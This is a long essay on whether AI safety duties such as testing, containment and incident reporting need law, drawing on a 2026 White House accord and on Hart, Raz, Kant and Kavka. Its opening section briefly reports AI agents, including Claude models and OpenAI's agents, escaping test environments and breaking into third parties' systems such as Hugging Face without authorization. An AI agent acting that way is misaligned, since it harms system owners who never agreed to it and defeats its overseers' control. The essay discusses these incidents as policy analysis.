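# Whether law is needed to secure AI safety duties beyond moral norms and private arrangements

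## AI safety duties and the things that can bind a company to them

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary AI safety agreement that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI of any kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *AISN #83* (2026). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an executive order on the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

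A public promise like this can hold an AI company to a standard of safety, as can conscience, customers, insurers, courts and regulators. People who want AI companies to behave safely disagree about how much they need to rely on law. The accord is a useful place to start because it contains so little law.

Each company commits to building four layers of control. Most of the accord's wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. The first layer is internal controls, through which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. It watches in particular for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into technical systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks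 whether these controls work and gets faults repaired. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form or had promised them before.

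Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the CBS News headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, also described it as voluntary. Nobody announced a mechanism for enforcing the commitments (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that ignores it faces no penalty, though Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to codify the four layers in law, and that they would carry them out whether or not anyone required it. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while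 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The dates help a little, because on 1 January a journalist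 can ask each company to name its auditor, and not answering would be embarrassing. But none of the December commitments requires a company to publish what the auditor finds.

### Five duties

An AI safety duty is a requirement on those who build or run AI systems to prevent, limit, investigate or report serious harm from them. A company may owe such a duty morally, to a customer under a contract, or to the state under a statute. The five duties below fall mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The duties differ widely in who gets hurt when a company neglects them and in whether anyone outside the company would notice.

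The most familiar AI safety duty is care for users. If a chatbot talks every night with a teenager in despair, the company that runs it should take steps to stop it from encouraging self-harm. Companies know they face legal risk here. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" around its chatbots, and cited uncertainty about which laws apply to the harm chatbots do.

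A developer should also test a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a bank's network. This duty tends to conflict with launch dates. According to Duball's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, which drew on company emails, OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then took place without adequate security checks.

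Another duty is to keep AI agents out of other people's systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, often by operating a computer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered third parties' systems without authorization, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed test incidents. In the best known, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The victims in such cases may have no contract with the developer, and so no chance to bargain for more care.

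Those disclosures fall under a fourth duty, to report incidents and risks both within the company and to outsiders. According to Basu, the *New York Times* revealed on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The last duty is to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot contain. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing. Rugaber and colleagues report that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". This is probably the most expensive of the five duties to keep, since the company gives up the revenue and a rival may release something similar anyway.

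The accord covers monitoring for dangerous capabilities and keeping models out of other people's systems. It covers reporting only in part, since information goes up to the board but none of the four layers obliges a company to tell a server's owner that an agent has broken into it. No layer sets a level of danger at which a model must stay unreleased. The accord addresses care for users only through a general statement that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust. Even if all six companies complied fully, a good part of what people ask of them would rest on something other than the accord.

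### What can bind a company

Five kinds of thing can make a company lose something if it ignores a safety duty. They differ in who decides what the duty requires, who acts when the company falls short, and what the company loses.

| Means | Who sets the standard | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral norm | Public opinion and the consciences of people in the company | The same people, by criticizing, resigning or taking their custom elsewhere | Guilt, reputation, staff, some customers |
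| Private arrangement | The parties who make it | The other party: in court if it is a contract, by complaint or exit if it is only a pledge | Damages, or the loss of an insurance policy or certificate; for a pledge, embarrassment |
| Professional code | The occupation's own body | That body's disciplinary panel | A reprimand or expulsion; the right to practise, if the law reserves the work for members |
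| Liability | Courts and legislatures, often in general terms that a court applies after the harm | The injured party, by suing | Compensation for the harm |
| Ex ante regulation | A legislature or an agency, in advance | A regulator or public lawyer | Fines, orders or a lost licence, even if nobody came to harm |

A moral norm is a standard enforced only by conscience and other people's approval or blame. Outsiders can hardly blame a company for breaking a rule they have never read. In August 2026, leading AI companies and the US government agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government kept its contents private, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The later accord, which Trump posted on social media with the signatures attached, is an improvement in this respect.

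A private arrangement is a contract, insurance policy, certification scheme or pledge that parties make for themselves. Courts enforce some of these but not others. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no court or regulator enforces as such. It is made like other private arrangements, but it binds the company in the way a moral norm does. The accord is a voluntary commitment, even though a president signed it. But when Google or Meta hires an auditor to satisfy the accord, the company and the auditor sign an ordinary contract. The auditor can sue for an unpaid fee and the company can sue over shoddy work, but a member of the public who doubts the audit normally cannot sue over it.

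The words "as such" matter in that definition because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue companies that deceive the public. A safety promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the commission.

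A professional code is a set of rules of conduct that an occupation makes for its members, sometimes backed by the power to expel them. That power matters most where the law reserves the work for members. A doctor who loses a medical licence has to stop treating patients, because a statute restricts who may practise medicine. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so an engineer expelled from a professional society could keep doing the same job. Codes also govern individuals, but a company usually decides whether to release a model.

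Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, chiefly under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability even a careful defendant pays for the harm it caused. Both require someone to sue. After the Hugging Face breach, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in a San Francisco court. According to Duball, the lawyers allege a violation of California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. California passed the act in the 1980s with human hackers in mind.

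Ex ante regulation consists of legal requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as tests, disclosures or licences. A safety statute is legislation that imposes such requirements on AI developers. California already has one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines its implementation. Unlike liability, ex ante requirements can be enforced even when no harm occurs. If a developer skips its tests and the model turns out to be harmless, nobody has a loss to sue over, but a regulator with a testing rule can still fine the developer.

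### Three questions in one

"Does AI safety need law?" sounds like a single question, but people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

One question is whether safety duties need any legal order at all, or whether companies would still protect their users and keep their agents contained without courts, enforceable contracts, property rights and police. Another is whether existing law is enough, mainly contract and tort, with help from older statutes such as the one in the OpenAI case. A third is whether legislatures should pass new safety statutes that set out what developers must do before anything goes wrong.

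Someone can consistently support a legal order and oppose new statutes. Trump seems to hold this position. He opposes federal AI legislation, yet he told reporters that when people put frontier models to bad use, "we are going to nab them", which requires criminal law and officers to enforce it. In a statement that Rugaber and colleagues quote, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, goes further and calls for "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. A legislature could impose liability without regulation, or regulation without liability. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected in the same report to putting "so much faith in self-policing", which is a reason not to rely on pledges but doesn't settle whether to use lawsuits or licences.

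Contracts, insurance and lawsuits, which opponents of regulation often recommend in its place, all depend on law. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a developer until the developer tests its models properly. The refusal puts pressure on the developer because, without cover, it would have to pay court judgments itself. The policy is worth buying because a court would make the insurer honour it. Someone who prefers these tools to a safety statute is therefore choosing one kind of law over another. Only someone who would rely on conscience, reputation and unenforceable pledges is arguing that AI safety can do without law. Even the accord does not go that far, since its board committees get their authority over managers from company law.

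Advocates of new statutes can fall into the same confusion in reverse. A proof that commerce collapses without courts would not show that AI developers need a licensing agency, so advocates have to argue for new statutes on their own merits. Part of that argument depends on how well existing law handles AI, which is still unclear. Duball notes that without concrete rules, it is hard to assess whether the developer of a system or the business that deploys it is liable. A statute might supply those rules and leave enforcement to private lawsuits, so better liability and new legislation could overlap.

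The answers may also differ from duty to duty. If an AI agent breaks into a server, the owner has a loss, a defendant and a statute to sue under today. But there is no one to bring a case when a company releases a model it should have held back and the release happens to cause no harm.

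## The functions of law and what it means to need it

A regulator that fines a developer for skipping a test and a court that enforces an auditor's contract both use law, but for different purposes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz sorted such purposes into four kinds in "The Functions of Law", a chapter of *The Authority of Law* (1979).

Law prevents undesirable behaviour and secures desirable behaviour, mainly through criminal law and tort. A statute against breaking into computers gives an AI company a reason to contain its agents. The company may fear the penalty, or it may want to obey the law and learn from the statute what that requires.

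Law also helps people make private arrangements. Nobody has to sign a contract, form a company or buy insurance, but people who want to can use legal rules that make the results binding.

Raz also lists providing services and redistributing goods among the functions of law. Taxes pay for roads, and they could pay for a public laboratory that tests AI models. A single developer would have little reason to fund such a laboratory if its rivals could use the findings for free.

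Finally, law settles disputes, by which Raz means those that existing rules leave open. In the OpenAI case, a judge may have to decide whether an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. Raz counts applying a clear rule to a clear breach as part of maintaining the legal system itself, along with making new law.

Raz calls these direct functions, because law performs them when people obey and apply it. Law also has indirect functions, which work through people's attitudes. If a testing statute made engineers more willing to object to a rushed launch, that would be an indirect effect, and possibly a valuable one.

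### What a function is

Even if preventing harm is a function of law, it doesn't follow that preventing harm from AI requires law. In *The Functions of Law* (1998), Leslie Green asked what it means to say that law has a function. Mihal (2017), in *Defending a Functional Kinds Account of Law*, quotes Green's definition, under which a consequence of a thing is its function if and only if the disposition to produce that consequence figures in the best explanation of why the thing exists or persists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them.

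Functions in this sense can be manifest (intended by someone) or latent (hidden social effects that keep an institution going). A critic of a safety statute might say that its manifest function is to protect the public and its latent function is to keep small competitors out of the market.

The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha observed that moral norms, habits and customs, like law, guide conduct and maintain order. Mihal replies to this objection that a thing can serve a function without having it. A kettle can hold a door open, but that isn't what a kettle is for. Mihal uses this distinction to defend the view that law's function is part of its essence, which Green rejects. Their disagreement hardly matters for AI safety, because an insurance policy might prevent some catastrophes even though that is probably not its function, since insurers sell policies to make money.

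Green thinks the means law uses set it apart more than the ends it serves. In *Law as a means*, Green lists as a fallacy the idea that if law is an instrument, it must always have instrumental value. Ehrenberg (2009), in *Defending the Methodological Space for a Neutral Functional Theory of Law*, separates three questions that people tend to conflate: what law's function is, whether that function is good, and whether law is a good way to perform it. A thing can also fail at its function. Ehrenberg notes that people built flying machines before the Wright brothers, and that we still call them flying machines. Likewise, a safety statute could have the function of preventing harm without preventing any.

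So a list of law's functions tells us what to look for. It can't tell us that nothing else would do.

### Duties without a legal system

In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagines a community with no legislature, courts or officials. Its members share rules against violence, theft and deception, and keep one another in line by social pressure. Hart calls rules like these, which tell people what they must or must not do, primary rules. He thinks a community could live successfully by such rules alone only if it were small, held together by kinship, common sentiment and belief, and in a stable environment.

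Frontier developers are certainly few. But they compete for the same customers, their technology changes from month to month, and most of the people whom their models could hurt have no part in any understanding the companies reach. Suppose all the same that every developer sincerely accepts one primary rule, that a company must test a model adequately before releasing it. (The example is invented, but the word "adequate" is a common one in real rules.)

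One developer puts automated questions to its model for a week, while another pays biologists to spend two months trying to get weapons advice out of its model. Each believes it has tested adequately, and nobody can show otherwise, because no text or official has the final say on what counts as adequate. Hart calls this defect uncertainty, and it is a problem even for people who want to comply. He contrasts an observer, who sees a red light and predicts that the traffic will stop, with a driver, who takes the light as a reason to stop. A conscientious engineer is like the driver in treating the duty to test as a reason to act, but can't tell what testing it requires.

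Hart's remedy for uncertainty is a rule of recognition, which identifies the rules that count as the group's own. In its simplest form, it refers to a written list, which people must accept as the proper way to settle doubts about the rules. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised minimum internal standards, but these could turn out to be six separate documents, each with no authority over the other five companies.

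If the developers agree on a set of test questions and then begin to release agents that operate computers by themselves, the old questions won't cover the new danger. In a community with only primary rules, a practice becomes a duty slowly, as people first treat it as optional, then do it habitually, and finally blame those who don't. Old duties fade just as gradually. Hart calls such rules static. His remedy is a rule of change, which gives some person or body the power to introduce new rules and repeal old ones. An agency with that power could publish a test for agents in March and make it compulsory from June.

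Hart puts the powers of private people under the same heading. When two companies make a contract, they change their own duties, much as a legislature changes everyone's. Without such powers, a hospital that preferred to test a model itself could not even release the developer from its duty to the hospital. Promising also depends on a basic power of this kind, and people can promise without law. A company can therefore take on new moral duties by making a pledge, but it can't impose them on a rival that refuses to sign.

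The remaining defect is the inefficiency of social pressure. Someone accuses a developer of releasing an inadequately tested model, the developer denies it, engineers and journalists take sides, and the dispute fades without being settled. The remedy is a rule of adjudication, which empowers someone to decide whether a breach occurred. Hart distinguishes the lack of a final decision from the lack of official punishment, and suggests that the lack of a decision is much more serious, since many societies remedied it long before they had official sanctions. If he is right, a tribunal that could declare a breach but not fine anyone would still be worth having, because customers and employees could act on its findings. Its decisions would also reduce uncertainty about what the rule requires, for example by establishing that a week of automated questions is inadequate testing.

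Developers therefore need someone to define "adequate", revise the definition and apply it. That role might not require a public authority. Ehrenberg points out that many private organizations define their officers' powers, make rules for members and penalize those who break them. An AI industry association could adopt a testing standard, amend it by vote and expel offenders. The case for law then depends on whether the association could keep members who would rather leave than comply, and whether it could bind companies that never joined.

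### What survives of Hart's story

Hart presents legal rules as cures for defects, and the metaphor makes law sound like something every community ought to want. Gardner (2013), in *Why Law Might Emerge*, calls Hart's story of how law begins a fable. Hart uses the story to show how the parts of a legal system fit together. He doesn't claim that any real legal system began this way, and his purpose doesn't require it.

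Gardner argues that Hart's account runs into trouble because a story needs motives. Hart has to explain why people would adopt these new rules, and in doing so he seems to recommend law, although he later described his account as morally neutral and not aimed at justifying law. Some critics have accused him of promoting law while claiming to describe it.

Gardner offers several possible answers. The people in the story might be wrong about their problems, or wrong about the cure. They might acquire a legal system and still have much to do before it gave them certainty. Law might be useful in their increasingly crowded and complicated circumstances but a burden elsewhere. Or every legal system might bring at least a little certainty and fairness, which some other evil could outweigh. Gardner thinks that much of what Hart wrote fits this last reading. Hart considered law's gains immense but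 thought they brought a risk that whoever controls a central power will use it to oppress people whose support they don't need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* likewise denies that Hart was committed to seeing law as an achievement. It adds that societies without law may be missing nothing. Whether law is necessary or even useful, it says, depends on the law's content and context.

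Hart's diagnosis still holds. A group that lives by shared duties can become unsure what those duties are, fail to update them and argue endlessly over breaches, and rules of recognition, change and adjudication could help. But we can't infer that a group with these problems would be better off with law. A statute that only required "adequate" testing would leave developers as uncertain as before, at least until a court ruled. Anyone who uses Hart to argue for AI legislation therefore has to show that developers actually have these problems and that the proposed rule would reduce them.

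### Why morality cannot fix a threshold

Many proposed safety rules contain numbers. A legislature might require outside testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or give a company 15 days to report a serious incident. Such rules are very hard to produce through moral norms, and *Justice and Morality*, another chapter of Hart's book, helps explain why.

Lawmakers can announce that an act will be a crime from 1 January, but people can't make a standard part of morality, or remove it, by deciding to. Hart compares announcing that an act will become immoral on a set date to a (possibly apocryphal) headmaster declaring that, from the start of the next term, it would be a tradition of the school for senior boys to wear a certain dress.

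A developer can conclude from moral reasoning that a more powerful model calls for more careful testing. But moral reasoning can't settle on an exact threshold, such as 10^26 operations, because no model becomes dangerous at exactly that point and any threshold within a wide range would be reasonable. Morality also has no institution that can choose one for everybody. A legislature can, and it can change the threshold when training methods improve. Hart also observes that legal requirements tend to be more specific than moral ones and to have more detailed exceptions. An exemption for small companies might be one example.

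Hart accepts that legislation sometimes raises a society's moral standards, and once a 15-day deadline is in force, people may well come to regard missing it as shabby. He lists four features of morality, including immunity from deliberate change. Cane (2012), in *Morality, Law and Conflicting Reasons for Action*, doubts that any of them clearly separates morality from law, and Hart concedes that traditions are also immune to deliberate change. But the point about thresholds requires only that nobody can set a moral standard by announcing it, which can be true without a sharp border between law and morality.

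The need for numerical thresholds is only a limited argument for law. Someone has to set a threshold, but it need not be a legislature, since companies can write a number into a contract or a joint pledge. Some duties, such as "Keep your agents out of other people's servers", are clear enough for most purposes without a number.

### Three things "needed" can mean

The claim that an AI safety duty needs law may mean that nothing else could do the job. Kant makes a claim this strong when he argues that even well-meaning people need a common judge, as does the philosopher Gregory Kavka when he argues that even morally perfect people would need government. To refute such a claim, one has to describe a way of doing the job without law that could work, even if it would be slow or expensive. Plausibly, only law, or something very like it, can set a testing threshold for companies that have agreed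 to nothing.

A weaker claim is that law would work better than the alternatives, with acceptable drawbacks. The economist Steven Shavell compares law and morality in roughly this way. Most everyday arguments for legislation take this form. A village can manage without a fire code, but people who want one think fewer houses would burn down with it. Similarly, someone might argue that AI companies already report some incidents voluntarily but would report more of them, and sooner, if the law required it.

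Law can be needed without being enough by itself, just as a plant needs water but will die if it gets nothing else. People also confuse these two ideas when they argue about law. Opponents of a statute often object that it would fail without honest engineers, but its supporters have not denied this. Law probably never works entirely alone. On Hart's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a legal system rests on a custom among its officials, who treat certain sources as binding because that is their shared practice. If the inspectors at an AI safety agency stopped caring what its rules required, another rule telling them to care would not help much.

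The comparative claim, that law would secure safety duties better than contracts and conscience alone, is usually the one that matters for policy. To justify acting, a legislature doesn't have to prove that contracts and conscience could never keep a dangerous model off the market. But showing that they sometimes fail isn't enough, because law sometimes fails too.

### An argument in four premises

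The case for making an AI safety duty a legal one can then run as follows:

1. Companies must perform the duty reliably.
2. Means other than the proposed legal rule do not secure that performance.
3. A feasible legal rule would secure it.
4. The costs of the rule do not exceed its gains.

If all four premises are true, there is a good case for the rule. To "secure" a duty means to bring performance close to the level the duty requires. It can't mean to "guarantee" performance, because no law would meet that standard; even laws against murder have not ended murder.

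How reliably companies must meet a safety duty depends on how much harm a lapse would cause. Occasional failures of a chatbot's safeguards may be tolerable if they do little harm and the company fixes them quickly. Incident records that showed this pattern would defeat the premise that companies need law to meet that duty reliably enough. Such records would matter less for a duty to withhold a model whose risks the developer can't contain, because a long run of harmless releases could still be followed by a disaster.

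The premise that moral norms and private arrangements are not enough to secure these duties is factual, and data showing that companies comply without law would refute it. The data would have to cover companies that signed no pledge, and launches where a rival was about to get ahead, since it is easy to keep a promise when nothing is at stake. The account of OpenAI executives pressing for faster tests supports the premise, though it concerns only one company.

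When the proposed rule is a new statute, the "other means" include contracts and lawsuits. Showing that conscience and reputation are too weak does not by itself establish the premise, because liability might be enough.

Research on testing could show that a legal rule is not feasible. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model can help build a weapon, a statute that requires proof will produce paperwork that does not establish whether the model is dangerous. Experience with similar rules could also be evidence, for instance if companies had moved their training abroad or passed every inspection while their accident rates stayed the same.

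The balance of costs and gains can be put in a formula. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a serious breach without the rule, p₁ the chance with it, H the harm a breach would do and C the yearly cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C.

Suppose a testing rule would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 10% to 4%. Its expected gain is 6% of $5 billion, or $300 million a year. The premise holds if the rule costs the industry and the public less than that. These figures are made up, but they show that only the six percentage points the rule removes count as its benefit. The better other means already work, the lower the risk without the rule (p₀) and the less a new rule can add.

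This premise would be defeated by evidence that the rule would delay valuable products for little extra safety, or that officials were likely to use it against companies that had displeased them. Hart had this kind of abuse in mind when he described the risks of central power. H is usually the most uncertain number. Two people can agree on all the others and still disagree about the law because one thinks the worst accident would cost $5 billion and the other thinks it could kill millions of people.

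## Whether well-meaning companies would still need law

*Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 1995) disputes James Madison's claim in *The Federalist*, number 51, that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." On Madison's view, people need law only because some of them behave badly, and a company whose managers sincerely cared about safety could do without it. Kavka points out that this idea has supporters across the political spectrum. Marxists expect the state to wither away once communism has changed people, and libertarians want government only to stop people from violating each other's rights.

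### Kavka's quarrelling angels

Kavka's angels want to do right and are morally blameless, but they know no more than ordinary people, so they have to act on incomplete evidence. Careful people can read the same evidence differently because it is complicated, because concepts are vague in borderline cases, or because their experiences have led them to weigh things differently. The philosopher John Rawls called such sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment.

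Angels can also disagree about morality itself, such as how far a principle extends, what its terms mean or what it requires in a particular case. Their interests can also conflict without anyone being at fault. *Prime Justice* (Estlund, 2017) gives the example of two neighbours who each have an interest in getting most of the water from a stream, though neither has yet done anything wrong.

Many of these disputes would end in compromise, but an angel may care more about the issue than about reaching agreement. For example, someone who believes that a new dam will drown a village has a moral reason to refuse an offer to build it slightly lower.

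Kavka argues that this kind of stubbornness would spread. If one "uncompromiser", who settles disputes only on her own terms, joins a population of compromisers, she will win every dispute with them. If people tend to copy what works, more and more of them will refuse to compromise, until disputes go unresolved everywhere. Kavka thinks this could happen without anyone becoming wicked, because there is more than one blameless way to behave and newcomers may imitate whichever succeeds.

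How far the decline goes depends on how bad a festering dispute is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each dispute is over something worth 1. Two compromisers get ½ each. An uncompromiser who meets a compromiser gets 1 and the compromiser gets nothing. Two uncompromisers get *d* each. If *d* is above zero, refusing to compromise always does better, and uncompromisers take over completely. If *d* is −1, because a festering dispute hurts both sides more than surrender would, uncompromisers stop spreading at a third of the population, where both strategies average ⅓. So Kavka's gloomiest outcome requires people who would rather let a dispute fester than give way. People may well feel that way about deep moral convictions, but probably not about stream water.

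Kavka also considers "avengers", who retaliate against uncompromisers, and "guardians", who ostracize them even when someone else was the victim. Either avengers or uncompromisers can dominate a population, and over a very long time the population might switch between the two states. Kavka notes that a formal model of punishment by third parties, such as guardians, needs quite restrictive assumptions to get its result.

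The angels could instead promise in advance to accept an arbitrator's decisions. Kavka replies that if compliance is voluntary, angels who rank other values above promise-keeping will refuse to promise, or will break the promise when something they value more is at stake. If someone enforces the decisions by coercion, the angels have what amounts to a government. Kavka uses "government" to mean roughly a body that can enforce its decisions on everyone in a territory, including people who never joined it, and that claims to do so legitimately. Such a body's decisions are final, which gives even a sincere dissenter a reason to give in. Each side can also expect its opponent to comply with the parts of a settlement that the opponent dislikes.

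### Kant's three defects

Kavka's argument is partly a prediction about how disputes would turn out, but Immanuel Kant's would hold even if the angels never quarrelled. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, reconstructs it from Kant's *Doctrine of Right*. Kant imagines people who have private rights against one another but no public institutions, and finds that their rights don't fit together, "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". For Kant, the problem is that nobody in a state of nature has the authority to make a private judgment binding on anyone else, whereas the problem in Hart's community without officials was that its rules worked badly.

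If you fence off a piece of unowned land, I now have a duty to keep out even when you are away, and I never agreed to it. If you buy a rare stamp I was saving up for, you disappoint me but give me no new duty, because I already had to leave the stamp alone when somebody else owned it. Kant asks how your act alone could put me under an obligation. It can't, unless a rule made in everyone's name, including mine, gives people the power to acquire land. Private associations can't supply such a rule for outsiders, because they have only the powers their members transfer to them.

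Even if everyone agrees about who owns what, without public enforcement I have no assurance that you will leave my things alone. On Kant's view, I then have no enforceable duty to leave yours alone, since I would be serving your purposes with no guarantee that you would respect mine. This resembles the worry, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, that whoever keeps a bargain first may be exploited. But Kant's argument applies even if you are virtuous, because I have no duty to assume that you are. A court that makes a thief return my pen, or pay for it, gives me the assurance I lacked, because my right to the pen then stays effective even when someone violates it.

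People can disagree in good faith about what a right covers. You and I may each believe we know where the boundary between our fields runs, yet place it ten metres apart. More rules won't necessarily help, since someone has to apply them, and a rule for applying them would need its own rule for how to apply it. Neither of us has to yield to the other's opinion, but a court can end the dispute because it has public authority to decide for both of us. Its verdict is final even though the court can make mistakes.

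These gaps correspond to the three branches of government: a legislature to authorize, an executive to enforce and a judiciary to apply the law. Kant did not always hold this view. In lectures on natural right that Ripstein cites, he said that people with the same insight into right and the same good will would not need a civil state, though Ripstein argues that this was not Kant's considered position. But the lecture's condition is very demanding because it requires shared insight as well as good motives, and Kavka's angels don't meet it.

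### Two developers and a 5% limit

Alder and Birch are two imaginary AI developers. Both sincerely accept a duty to hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. They have trained nearly identical models and shared all their test results. Alder puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, but Birch, which gives more weight to dangers that tests tend to miss, puts it at 10%.

Neither company is fooling itself. Kavka calls a belief "motivated" when the believer's wishes biased the search for evidence, even if the belief fits that evidence, and we can suppose that neither company's search was biased in this way. Nor is either company trying to beat the other to market, as real rivals might. Both follow their consciences, which lead Alder to release its model and Birch to withhold its own. Birch's restraint protects nobody, because Alder's model is already available.

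Even if every developer is well-meaning, the one most confident that a model is safe determines whether it is released, so adding developers raises the chance of a dangerous release. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. With one developer, the chance of a release is 20%. With six who judge independently, it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Developers who share evidence would tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure would probably be lower, but good intentions alone would not reduce it to 20%.

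Alder could deny that it is imposing its opinion on anyone, because its reason for releasing the model is that the risk is low, not that *Alder* believes it is low. The philosopher David Enoch makes an objection of this kind to arguments like Kant's. Koltonski (2021), in *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant's Argument for Rule by Law*, answers with games such as baseball. A runner and a fielder may disagree about whether the runner reached the base in time, each sincerely believing that he saw what happened. One of them may even be right. But the game can't continue with the runner both safe and out, so a player who carries on as if his own call were correct imposes that call on everyone. Baseball therefore needs someone with the authority to settle honest disagreements.

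Koltonski's argument fits the case of the two developers better than Ripstein's does, because it applies even when there is a correct answer. One estimate of the risk may well be better than the other, but Alder still imposes its own estimate on everyone, and it would not accept Birch doing the same.

Kant's points about property matter less here, because a catastrophe threatens people's bodies, and he thinks people have a right to their own bodies without having to acquire it. But even that right has unclear limits. Ripstein asks whether I wrong you if I startle you with a shout at the edge of a cliff without touching you. How much risk a company may impose on strangers is a similar question, and someone has to give one answer that applies to everyone.

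So Alder and Birch agree to appoint an arbitrator. The arbitrator can decide which risk estimate the companies must act on, though that authority doesn't help it discover the true risk. Even averaging the two estimates requires choosing a method. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, which keeps the model off the market, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 3.2%, which allows its release. Statisticians use both, and Alder and Birch could sincerely disagree about which to use. The arbitrator can also settle what counts as a catastrophe and who has to prove their case when there is little evidence.

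None of this obviously requires a state. If both companies promise to accept the ruling and keep their word, a retired statistician could arbitrate. But suppose the statistician rules that the risk is 5.5%, and Alder believes that its model would save thousands of lives in hospitals. Alder then has a moral reason to break its promise as well as one to keep it. Kavka doubts voluntary arbitration because it is unclear whether even a conscientious company would comply in that position.

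### Angels without a state

In *Why not anarchism?* (2022), Brennan and Freiman think truly good people would accept the ruling. They defend ideal anarchism, the view that a perfectly just society would not need a state, and count the philosophers G.A. Cohen and Jacob Levy on their side. Their claim is about ideal people, so it leaves open whether real people need a state.

In one adaptation of the camping trip that Cohen used to argue for socialism, the campers share food, follow the customs of the campsite and talk through any new rules, with nobody in charge. Then a camper called Sylvia refuses to rely on the others' good will and wants some of them to enforce the rules with sharp sticks. On this view, the campers need something like a state only once they stop trusting one another. Levy similarly observes that if everyone complies with justice, there is no crime for a state to control,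 and Cohen held that in a truly just society nobody would have to force people to pay taxes for the sake of equality.

Brennan and Freiman reply to Kavka that real baseball players and their teams take salary disputes to private arbitrators and accept the results, and that morally flawless people should find this easier. Brennan and Freiman also doubt that someone who lets a dispute fester until she gets her way is morally flawless. A state might not help with such people. Someone who refuses to compromise but would accept losing an election could also accept losing an arbitration, and someone who would accept neither will fight for control of the state. Brennan and Freiman concede that this is speculative, but so is Kavka's prediction, and they think that if the two are equally plausible, anarchism should be preferred because coercion needs a justification.

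In an earlier book, Freiman made the related complaint that theorists such as Kavka and Rawls seem not to analyse the state and its alternatives on equal terms, according to *Unequivocal Justice*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, allows that angels might need a state in bizarre cases, such as a comic-book villain making 95% of people believe that everyone else is a murderer. But the post argues that in normal circumstances, good people would recognize one another as good and settle their disagreements peacefully.

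The anarchists have a good answer to Kavka's claim that stubbornness would take over. Their point about elections is weaker because it overlooks how many zealots there are. A state can make a few zealots comply with a decision that most people accept, even if it could not control a whole population of them. A purely voluntary scheme cannot force even those few to comply.

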